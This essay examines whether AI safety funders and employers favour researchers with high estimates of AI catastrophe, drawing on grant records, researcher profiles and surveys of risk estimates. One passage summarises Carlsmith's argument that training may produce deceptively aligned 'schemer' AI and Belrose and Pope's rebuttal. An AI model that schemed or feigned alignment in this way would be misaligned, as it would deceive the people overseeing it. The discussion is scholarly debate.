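Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for AI safety grants. No safety-aligned funder has released success rates broken down by applicants' beliefs, and outside critics have argued mostly from individual cases.

Manifund is the easiest place to start because outsiders can study it without permission. A researcher could collect every AI safety proposal on the site, classify the applicants by what they had previously written about AI catastrophe, and compare the share of requested money each group raised. The result would apply only to people willing to ask for money in public, and many of the projects are small. Donors on the site also act separately, so a low success rate for doubters might not reflect how any one funder treats them.

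EA Funds could study this question much better using the Long-Term Future Fund's application files. The fund received about 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the period its report covers, and managers rated many of them. An outside team could classify the applicants under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals. The fund's closure in 2026 may make this easier, since applicants would not have to worry about the study affecting their next request to the same managers.

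Coefficient could support a similar study with its call for AI governance proposals, because the short application form should produce far more rejected applications than its usual process does. An analyst could check whether applicants who doubt AI catastrophe did worse than believers who knew the funder's thinking equally well. Only Coefficient can release the forms, and the applicants did not submit them for research.

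Readers can also use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists to compare assessors who looked at the same applicant. Because the proposal is identical, differences in quality are much less of a problem. In 2025 the group assigned to freedom gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1,561,000, and the main group gave it $46,000. For SecureDNA, a project to screen orders for synthetic DNA, the main group gave $1,423,000 and the freedom group $77,000. Differences this large suggest that an applicant's chances depend heavily on who is assessing. If assessors with high risk estimates consistently gave less to doubters than other assessors gave to the same applicants, that would be evidence of bias.

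The published amounts are too crude for this. Two of the six main assessors, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and presumably couldn't recommend money for it. Assessors also give less to a project that someone else is already funding. The assessors' original estimates would be better data, and Tallinn's fund could release them with the names removed. But three of the twelve assessors chose to stay anonymous, and in such a small group it might be easy to guess who they were.

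## Optimists in safety jobs and how safety organisations hire

An employer has to work every day with a researcher who doubts AI catastrophe, while a funder can pay for one project and have no further contact. Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Alex Turner are known for optimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Of the three, only Belrose clearly received a large commitment from a safety-aligned funder after going public as an optimist.

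| Researcher | Clear public optimism | Money or post | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintin Pope | Prize essay, 2023 | Doctoral place, 2019 | The place |
| Quintin Pope | Prize essay, 2023 | $50,000 prize, September 2023 | The optimism |
| Nora Belrose | Essay against an AI pause, by October 2023 | $2.6 million grant to EleutherAI | The optimism |
| Alex Turner | Essay on weak arguments for catastrophe, 2024 | Five Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2020 to 2023 | The grants |

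### A student who stopped worrying

When Pope finished his physics degree in 2019, he thought AI was on course to end badly. He chose Oregon State University for his doctorate partly because its AI research had steady funding. There he studied how tiny changes to a film review could make a language model switch its verdict from positive to negative, and the work made him less apprehensive. In a February 2024 interview for the university's *The conscience of AI*, he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He was more concerned about censorship and about a few people controlling the technology.

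So the university did not knowingly take on an optimist, but Open Philanthropy knowingly rewarded one when it gave him the prize for his essay on evolution. Five months later he was still a doctoral student, which is normal and doesn't suggest that any safety organisation had turned him down. He told the university that he and other optimists were preparing material to make their case to the public.

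### A grant to a critic of the AI pause

Belrose led interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI systems, at the nonprofit EleutherAI. Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that halting AI development would do more harm than good. According to Scene Wiki's *Nora Belrose*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the essay was well known by 5 October 2023, when the blog discussed it.

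Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,642,273 to EleutherAI over four years, or about $660,000 a year, to support Belrose's research and hire assistants. Because the grant was for one named person's work, Open Philanthropy probably knew Belrose's views.

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and joined Belrose in the talks, remembered them as pleasant and very easy. They spent about half an hour explaining their research and another half hour discussing what they wanted to do next. Biderman noticed no hostility towards the organisation. She described shared research interests but didn't say whether anyone brought up catastrophe.

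Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI and one of the more alarmed people in the field, had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and been turned down. One of the fund's managers recalled that EleutherAI's work had looked to them like research that makes AI more capable, and that they had told Leahy they would be interested in alignment research by some of the same people. Another funder paid the optimist, so the type of work seems to have mattered more than anyone's risk estimate.

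Belrose kept criticising the funder's ideas after the grant. Within months, Belrose and Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which attacks a report by Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith had considered why training might produce a "schemer", the sort of deceptively aligned system that Wheaton thought unlikely. There are more possible schemers than sincerely well-behaved systems, because a schemer could have almost any goal while a sincerely well-behaved system needs fairly specific ones. Other things being equal, training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer.

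Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A network that has seen 992 of these problems could get those right and give any answers to the rest, so nearly every function that fits the examples is useless on new problems. Yet researchers have trained a network on 992 examples and found that it does learn to add. Training must favour some solutions heavily over others, and counting the possibilities can't show which. The reply removes one reason to expect schemers but doesn't show that they are unlikely.

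### Turner's change of emphasis

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) took up a draft of the same argument and added his own complaints. Bostrom and others had written that reinforcement learning creates systems that try to maximise reward. Turner replied that in the common methods, reward mostly controls how strongly each example changes the network, and that a system trained this way need not have reward as its goal. He wrote that because of this mistake he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking.

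The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for some of those hours. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list $30,000 in 2020 for work on when AI designs seek power, $30,000 in 2021 for work on unwanted side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship. In spring 2023, the fund granted $115,411 for a team of five that Turner led and $220,000 for a year of his own research. Habryka recommended the $220,000 grant despite disagreeing with Turner's approach.

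Turner received all this money before the 2024 essay, when he may not have been much of an optimist. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, he says that AI "will go very wrong by default". He also describes research he was doing around 2023, on steering language models and on AI systems that solve mazes. The grants are therefore poor evidence that the fund would back a doubter.

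They did help to develop shard theory, an idea that optimists use. Turner helped to formulate the theory, which holds that a mind acquires many partial values, each active in certain situations, instead of a single drive for reward. If that is right, training might give an AI some decent values even when the reward is imperfect. The fund also gave $40,000 to Logan Smith and $100,000 to David Udell for work connected with the theory.

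Turner wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* as a memo for a retreat, and he thanked people there for dozens of interesting conversations. Online replies ranged from "Solid post!" to "This is a deeply confused post." One reader accepted his main point but put the chance of a schemer at about 5%, where Turner's wording suggested something like 0.1%. Most contentious papers get a similar mix of responses, so it's hard to see these as punishment.

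Another reader asked about training AI systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many different situations. Turner had set that case aside, and he agreed that it could be "a very bad idea". Developers have since moved much closer to this kind of training, so the essay is less reassuring than it was in 2024. He had also listed dangers that still worried him, including states misusing AI and companies handing decisions to it under competitive pressure.

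Alex Turner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to his MATS page. The company doesn't need philanthropists' money, so his job there is weak evidence of how nonprofits hire. His work with MATS is better evidence, because the Long-Term Future Fund gave the programme $316,000 in 2022. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, and its page credits Turner with projects from several cohorts. Turner, an optimist, has therefore helped to train people whom safety organisations go on to hire.

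### Optimists who leave by themselves

Some optimists leave safety jobs by choice. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His former employer now has one fewer optimist, and a count of its staff would look the same if it had dismissed him for his opinion.

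David Dalrymple stayed in his job as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, after he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Someone who puts the risk at 5% still has plenty of reason to work on the problem. Garriga-Alonso left because he thought more of his kind of work wouldn't help, and people who come to believe that will tend to leave, whatever their estimate of the risk.

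### What recruiters look for

The hiring criteria that safety organisations have described in public mix motivation, knowledge and contacts. They are less blunt than a rule against hiring anyone whose risk estimate falls below some figure.

Coefficient Giving advertised for AI grantmakers in spring 2026. It told applicants that they would probably move more than $30 million in their first year to projects that its staff think will address catastrophic risks from AI, and that their colleagues were all working toward common goals. An applicant who thinks there are no such risks would find the job absurd, but one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could do it well, provided they accept Berger's argument about small chances of enormous losses.

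A grantmaker on the AI governance team wrote in 2025 that outsiders wrongly imagine everyone there thinks alike, although there is broad consensus on some things. A manager had pressed the grantmaker to form opinions before hearing other people's, and colleagues had changed their minds in response even to a very junior member of staff. The team sounds like a good place to disagree about which project to fund, but it's less clear how far the consensus extends or what would happen to somebody who rejected it.

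A different test is whether applicants know the field's main arguments. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen proposes that MATS ask applicants to explain the basic views of a leading voice in AI safety without using the internet or a language model. He would be very impressed by someone who could set out the main points of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. As far as is known, MATS has not adopted his suggestion. Belrose, Pope and Turner would all pass easily, since they have spent years criticising such arguments. A capable engineer who had never read about the subject would fail, so the test has the same drawback for doubters as the preference for familiarity in Coefficient's call for proposals.

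The Future of Life Institute's profile of Turner centres on the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" A sceptic can answer honestly only by disputing the premise. The profile isn't a job application, but a recruiter who asked the same question in an interview would be testing belief as well as motivation, perhaps unintentionally.

Contacts also matter, because the managers in the Long-Term Future Fund's report often rely on references when they can't judge the work themselves. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's central research and relied largely on other people's good opinion of her. Another manager became much keener on a team with no established research record after two well-known safety researchers vouched for it. Linchuan Zhang supported a forecasting company partly as an investment in people who wanted to do effective altruist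 work. These are grants, but small employers judge unknown candidates in much the same way. An optimist from outside the field may have excellent references, but from people nobody on the panel has heard of.

### The case for hiring people who share the mission

An old argument about hiring for shared values revived when Epoch staff left to found Mechanize. Supporters of such hiring argue that donors can end up funding an outlook they never chose if a grantee's staff change direction. Because AI moves quickly, an organisation in the field has more room to drift than one working on malaria prevention. They also argue that staff who care about the same outcome need less supervision and are less likely to take what they have learned to a company the donors would never have funded.

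The opposing case is that a group whose members all accept an assumption will seldom check it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each believer has a 5% chance of noticing a serious flaw in the assumption and each doubter has a 30% chance. If ten believers worked independently, at least one would notice the flaw about 40% of the time. With eight believers and two doubters, the figure would be 67%. Real colleagues influence one another, but a funder that is unsure of its premises should be willing to pay something for a better chance of finding such flaws.

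One participant in the Mechanize discussion argued that the community should stay open to criticism of its main empirical assumptions, but should still condemn people who adopt contrarian opinions with too much confidence and then act on them in harmful ways. That is reasonable, but the people who decide how much confidence is too much will usually be the ones whose assumptions are being criticised.

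Others concluded that funders should assess the whole organisation as well as its proposal. This would protect donors without any test for employees, but it would also give directors good reason to worry about outspoken staff.

Much of the quarrel comes from using "values" to cover beliefs as well. Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, differed from safety funders in his values, since he was largely comfortable with humans losing control. Pope differs in his beliefs. He wants AI to remain under control and thinks it probably will, and he worries that a few people could use it to stop social progress. An employer who hired strictly for values would turn away Barnett and take Pope. But interviewers can ask for a candidate's risk estimate more easily than they can judge the candidate's values. A recruiter who treats a low estimate as a sign of not caring will reject the people whose criticism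 harms the mission least.

The harm from screening out optimists also depends on the job. A campaign group that wants a pause in AI development can fairly require its spokesperson to believe in one, but it has much less reason to require this of its accountant. Requiring a high estimate of the danger from a researcher before hiring them to estimate it would defeat the purpose of the job.

### Where the grantmakers come from

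In 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group used LinkedIn profiles and funders' staff biographies to check the careers of AI grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of the profiles or biographies showed experience making grants at a traditional foundation.

Only six people had worked in philanthropy or charities outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job. Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held charity jobs unrelated to grants. The typical career went from AI safety research to running a small effective altruist project and then to grantmaking.

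The compiler had a grievance, because the group had struggled to learn what its funders expected. However, the five funders saw the article a week before publication. Several people sent corrections, but the compiler thought none affected the main finding.

The complaint was more about method than opinion. For five years the compiler had helped run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties, where judges scored every application against published criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. The compiler wrote that AI safety funders mostly use informal judgement, which lets grantmakers favour whatever feels comfortable.

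Published scores would give doubters some protection, because a reviewer who disliked an applicant's opinions would have to mark down something specific, such as the research plan, and most people are reluctant to lie so directly. The compiler would still let funders override the total if they explained why in writing. But the scoring criteria can themselves be biased. If they awarded ten points for "understanding of catastrophic risk", reviewers could penalise doubters while following the rules.

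The census is very weak evidence about beliefs, because a LinkedIn profile doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Thorstad spent three years at an institute funded largely by effective altruists and became one of the sharpest critics of the case for catastrophe, while a former officer of a traditional foundation might be terrified of AI. The census does show that the grantmakers have similar careers, which makes it more likely that they know the same people and have read the same things. Somebody would have to ask them whether they also agree about the danger. Because the census covers only the people who got the jobs, it also can't distinguish a hiring filter from self-selection.

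A related dispute broke out in 2026 over Coefficient Giving's recruitment. Its staff wrote that a shortage of grantmakers was holding up funding, that they routinely hired fewer people than planned, and that they had extended the application deadline to 24 May for lack of applications. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, complained that organisations in effective altruism plead for applicants, then decide that none of the thousands of clever people who put a lot of effort into applying are suitable. He had seen a Coefficient employee explain that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior and already focused on AI safety, with perhaps six years' experience.

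Muehlhauser partly disagreed with that description. He replied that some jobs did need years of experience but that generalists could come straight from university, and he named four colleagues on his team who had joined early in their careers and had soon directed a great deal of money. Another user pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Someone who wanted to make grants for research on raising human intelligence said that staff had not answered messages asking whether it was worth applying.

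Four people are too few to establish a preference for famous universities, and graduates of Harvard and Oxford disagree about AI as much as anyone. The exchange is more useful as evidence about the other requirement, several years of work focused on AI safety. If a post really requires that, most doubters won't qualify, because few people spend six years on a problem they don't believe in.

### Asking employers whether they would discriminate

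Psychologists have studied a similar question about their own profession more directly. In *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) surveyed members of the field's main professional society, most of whom were liberals. They asked whether a colleague's conservative politics would affect respondents' decisions, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with 4 meaning "somewhat". The table gives the share who chose 4 or higher.

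| Decision | At least "somewhat" willing to discriminate |
|---|---|
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% |
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% |
| Choosing between equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% |

More liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate. The number who admitted it is striking, since most academics would be ashamed to. The figure was highest for hiring, perhaps because respondents would have to work with a colleague for decades but could soon forget a bad paper.

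The study has several weaknesses. Fewer than 300 people, a small part of the society's membership, answered these questions, and those who cared most about politics may have been the most likely to reply. Respondents predicted their own behaviour, and real hiring committees might behave better or worse. The questions about papers and grants described work that seemed to take a conservative perspective, so a reviewer who objects to any political slant in science could have answered "somewhat" without being prejudiced against conservatives.

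The survey also asked only about discrimination against conservatives. Honeycutt and Freberg later asked academics in a range of subjects about both sides, and found that conservatives were willing to discriminate against liberals too. Discrimination in psychology would still hurt conservatives more, because liberals hold most of the votes.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of AI safety organisations, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe two equally qualified candidates to staff, one who puts the risk of catastrophe below 1% and one who puts it at 30%, and ask which they would favour. Some respondents should be asked about hiring an accountant, some about an engineer who builds monitoring tools, and some about a head of strategy. Favouring the more worried candidate might be sensible when hiring a head of strategy, but it would be hard to defend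 as part of the mission when hiring an accountant.

The survey should also include organisations run by doubters, such as Mechanize, to learn whether they would turn away an applicant worried about AI catastrophe just as readily. The main practical difficulty would be keeping respondents anonymous, since a grantmaking team may have only a dozen members.

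## How widely risk estimates vary among employed safety researchers

Several people have surveyed safety researchers about how likely they think a catastrophe is. Such surveys can show whether people with low estimates hold jobs in the field, though not whom employers turned away. The published answers range from about 2% to 98%. Very few are below 5%, although answers that low are common among other AI researchers.

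### The field's leaders in 2026

The most recent figures come from people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. In February the organisers asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points.

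The 59 respondents do not agree on a figure for the risk. Someone who puts it at 5% would probably make very different plans from someone who puts it at 95%. Nine respondents answered 70% or more, but none gave an estimate as low as Quintin Pope's, which is below 1%.

It is hard to tell how many of these respondents doubt AI catastrophe in particular, because the question covered every cause and combined extinction with disempowerment. An answer of 5% might include 2% for nuclear war or an engineered disease. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

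A critic on an effective altruism forum objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a cluster of views common in that movement. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended essays by some of its most prominent members before polling everyone, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders.

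One organiser accepted the first point for an event about existential risk. The organiser replied to the second that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The essays probably matter less for the risk estimates, because the critic was mainly worried about those that urged more attention to people using AI to seize power. Those essays would affect answers about priorities more than answers about risk.

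The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem, though it isn't obvious which way it biased the answers. Another commenter listed groups outside the cluster, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academics in machine learning. MIRI and the pause campaigners tend to be very worried and the academics less so, so inviting a broader group might have added both higher and lower risk estimates.

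A third commenter pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far away have less reason to become safety leaders. Researchers who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security even if invited.

### Surveys of staff in 2020 and 2021

Leaders may hold different views from their employees. Two older surveys covered researchers at particular organisations. In August 2020 a team wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance at places such as Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts and MIRI, and 75 replied. In May 2021 a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied.

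| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 2020 | AI causes one within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| 2021 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| 2021 | The future is drastically worse because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | 40% |
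| 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

In the first survey, at least half of respondents put the risk over the next 50 years at 5% or less, which is at or below the bottom of the range Open Philanthropy gave for its contest judges.

The medians don't show that the field became more worried between 2020 and 2021. The 2020 question included catastrophes from misuse of AI and from wars that AI made worse, while the last 2021 question covered only systems that fail to do what people wanted. The narrower question should have produced a lower estimate, but its median was three times as high.

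Some of the difference may come from the answer forms. In 2020 respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low numbers look normal. In 2021 they typed in their own numbers. The 2021 wording also confused people, because a wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best possible one. One respondent reported giving a compromise between the answer for that reading and the answer for outright disaster.

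The two surveys also reached different people. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021. MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than most others, but their answers don't explain the whole gap. Without those five, the first 2021 median falls from 20% to 15% and the second stays at 30%.

One person's estimate can change a lot with its assumptions. When the 2020 team also asked respondents to imagine that effective altruists and people with similar ideas did no further work on AI safety or governance, the median estimate rose from 10% to 25%.

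Part of the spread is noise. The median respondent in 2020 rated their confidence in their answers about particular disaster scenarios at 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty). One person in 2021 refused to give single numbers and instead gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%. Another warned that a change of mood could move their answers by tens of percentage points. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". The standard deviation of 24 points in 2026 therefore probably overstates how far people's settled opinions differ.

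Respondents may also have adjusted their answers to suit other people. In 2021 they knew that the person asking worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, which could have raised their estimates. One forum user described pressure in the opposite direction. In the 2020 survey, they felt odd answering 65% where they expected respected colleagues to answer 10%, but they gave their real estimate anyway. Someone with an unusually low estimate might feel just as awkward, and nobody knows whether the upward or downward pressure was stronger.

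### Counting the low answers

The 2021 survey's author published every answer in a spreadsheet without names, so anyone can count the low risk estimates. This table leaves out the person who gave ranges.

| Estimate | Too little safety research | AI systems not doing what people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to just under 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% to just under 10% | 4 | 2 |
| Exactly 10% | 10 | 5 |
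| Above 10% but below 50% | 16 | 16 |
| 50% or more | 11 | 18 |

Sixteen of 43 people (37%) answered 10% or less on the first question, and nine (21%) did on the second. The lowest answer was 1.9%, from a technical safety researcher at OpenAI who was fairly sure that people would eventually build AGI and took even that level of risk seriously.

Two people in the field misjudged their colleagues' estimates, one guessing too high and the other too low. The survey's author had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% on a question close to the first one. Of the 19 respondents who roughly fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. A forum user who had worked on AI risk predicted a median of 6% across all respondents, but the actual median was 20%. Both errors are a reason to be wary of insiders' claims that "everyone" in AI safety thinks the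 same.

The spreadsheet also lists employers for those who named one.

| Employer | People | Too little safety research | AI systems not doing what people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 26% to 98% | 66% to 98% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 8% to 50% | 10% to 56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2% to 25% | 2% to 30% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 5% to 25% | 6% to 50% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 10% to 68% | 15% to 63% |
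| Not stated | 16 | 3% to 92% | 3% to 95% |

On both questions, the lowest answer from MIRI is higher than the highest from OpenAI. The samples are tiny, but they show how staff at one employer can mostly agree even when opinions across the field vary widely. A researcher with a 3% estimate might have felt at home at OpenAI but out of place at MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's row is the most relevant to the dispute over funding. At least one of its staff in 2021 put the risk at about 5%. Of the four respondents who named it as their employer, none went above 25% on the first question, and three gave 35% or more on the second. The funder evidently did not require its researchers to think disaster was likely, though by its own reasoning a 5% risk is still easily high enough to justify its AI programme.

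People can also become more doubtful after they join. In 2020, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had become less convinced by the best-known scenario, in which a single AI system quickly grows powerful enough to take over the world. All of them were still working in or near AI safety. They had not necessarily become less worried overall, because many may have decided that some other disaster would come first.

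### How other AI researchers compare

Low estimates are much more common outside the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction at 5% or more, so 42% put it below 5%. Only two of the 43 safety researchers in the 2021 spreadsheet gave less than 5% on either question, and none of the 59 people at the 2026 summit did.

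Chance can't explain this difference. If 42% of the people at the summit had held estimates below 5%, the probability that none of the 59 would report one would have been less than one in a trillion. The summit's question included disempowerment and causes other than AI, which explains some of the difference. But it also stopped at 2100, which should have lowered the answers, while the AI researchers considered the long run. Low estimates do seem to be rarer within the AI safety field.

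Few safety researchers give estimates near zero, which sets them apart from other AI researchers. Their high estimates are less distinctive, because some other AI researchers are as alarmed as anyone in AI safety. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI researchers' answers to a similar question in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

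Field (2025) compared the two groups in a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to five of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
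| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers divided by seven, so there were probably only seven of them. If so, their answers to the first statement, that the risks are overstated, add up to 11. The total would be seven if they all strongly disagreed, and each person who agreed would add at least three, so at most one of them agreed. By the same arithmetic, nobody agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

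Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the study. Its fellows shared an admissions process and a reading list, which may be why the group looks so uniform. Researchers across the whole field may disagree more.

The other experts were less dismissive than the first row suggests. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Those people may well have thought the danger was exaggerated but real, a view compatible with taking a job in AI safety.

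Field also found that many experts had barely heard of the main ideas in AI safety. 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the claim Dmitri Gallow examined on his fellowship. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Doubt could also cause the unfamiliarity, by discouraging people from reading about the subject. Participants' opinions hardly changed when Field randomly assigned them to read different short texts, some of which argued for concern.

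The newest large survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did not ask for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, so they asked people to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. They analysed 4,260 answers from June and July 2024. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

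The 3% counts only the AI researchers who put extinction first among their concerns, so it may leave out others who believe in the danger. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But the figure does suggest that few AI researchers would choose a career because of this concern. If safety organisations mostly recruit from those who put it first, their staff will differ from most AI researchers even if nobody screens applicants for their views.

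### Why fair and unfair hiring can look the same

Self-selection can produce a very large gap with no employer involved. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard University gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started. The average among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 was 16.2%. The audience was on average more worried than the safety leaders at the summit, and the only thing that had selected them was their interest in attending. (The Harvard question had slightly different wording, and two years of AI progress had passed.)

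An invented example shows how this complicates the evidence about hiring. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 able researchers have low estimates of the risk, 300 have middling ones and 100 have high ones. More worried people are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so 2% of the first group apply, 20% of the second and 50% of the third. A fair employer hires a tenth of the applicants from each group.

| | Low estimate | Middling estimate | High estimate |
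|---|---|---|---|
| Able researchers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Applicants to the fair employer | 12 | 60 | 50 |
| People it hires, on average | 1.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Applicants to the biased employer | 24 | 60 | 50 |
| People it hires, on average | 1.2 | 6 | 5 |

About one in ten of the fair employer's staff have low risk estimates, compared with six in ten of the able researchers. Someone who saw only those two figures might easily accuse the employer of discrimination.

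Now suppose that 4% of the researchers with low estimates apply to a second employer, twice as many as before, but it hires them at half the rate of other applicants. It ends up with the same mix of staff. A survey of employees would give the same median, range and share of low answers at both organisations, even though the second has a substantial hiring filter.

Knowing who had applied would help, but a survey might still be too small to detect the filter. Of the biased employer's 134 applicants, 24 (18%) have low estimates. A sample of 59 staff, the number who answered at the summit, should include about 11 people with low estimates if the employer hired fairly, and about six with the filter. But a fair employer with the same applicants would also produce a sample with six or fewer about 8% of the time by chance.

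The surveys rule out a strict, field-wide requirement for high estimates. If every safety organisation required an estimate of at least 20%, the 2021 spreadsheet should not contain 20 people below that level on the first question and 14 on the second, unless they changed their minds after being hired or hid their views from employers and then revealed them in a survey. A few might have done so, but it is unlikely that so many did. An individual employer could still have such a rule, and MIRI's answers would look much the same whether it screened out doubters or they never applied.

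The data would fit a much lower threshold. None of the 102 people who gave single figures in 2021 and 2026 answered below 1%, which could be because employers have an unwritten rule against hiring people with such low estimates, or because those people choose not to enter the field. Pope's prize and Nora Belrose's grant show that funders will sometimes pay prominent optimists, but not how an ordinary applicant with a 0.5% estimate would fare in an interview.

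A better staff survey could reveal more about hiring bias, without access to rejected applications, by asking researchers what their risk estimate was when they first looked for work in AI safety and how many jobs they applied for before someone hired them. In the example, a researcher with a low estimate would need about ten applications to get an offer if employers were fair and about 20 if they were biased. Enough people would probably take part to make the survey worthwhile, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. The main weakness is that doubters may give up after three or four rejections. The survey would then reach only the doubters who had been lucky early, and it would understate the bias.

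## Complaints that dependence on a few funders silences dissent

Critics say that people in AI safety often avoid stating low risk estimates in public, though they may give them in anonymous surveys, because nearly all of them depend on the same few funders. But the best-known complaints come from people who criticised the effective altruism movement and its methods, most of whom take the danger from AI seriously. People who think catastrophe is almost certain complain that the largest funder passes them over too.

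### How *Democratising Risk* was received

Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. The paper argued that existing ways of studying threats to humanity's survival were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. Cremer and Kemp questioned what they called the techno-utopian approach, which treats the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the main thing to prevent. They wanted the field to include people with more varied beliefs and to give the public more say in decisions about risk.

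Cremer wrote that people should of course work on existential risk, and the paper complained that researchers too readily dismissed the option of stopping a dangerous technology. The two authors did not argue that AI was safe, and their views are closer to those of campaigners for an AI pause than to those of optimists such as Quintin Pope.

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). More than 20 people reviewed drafts, and the authors chose about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers were careful and helpful, but others alleged poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars warned privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.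 Cremer wrote that the authors lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

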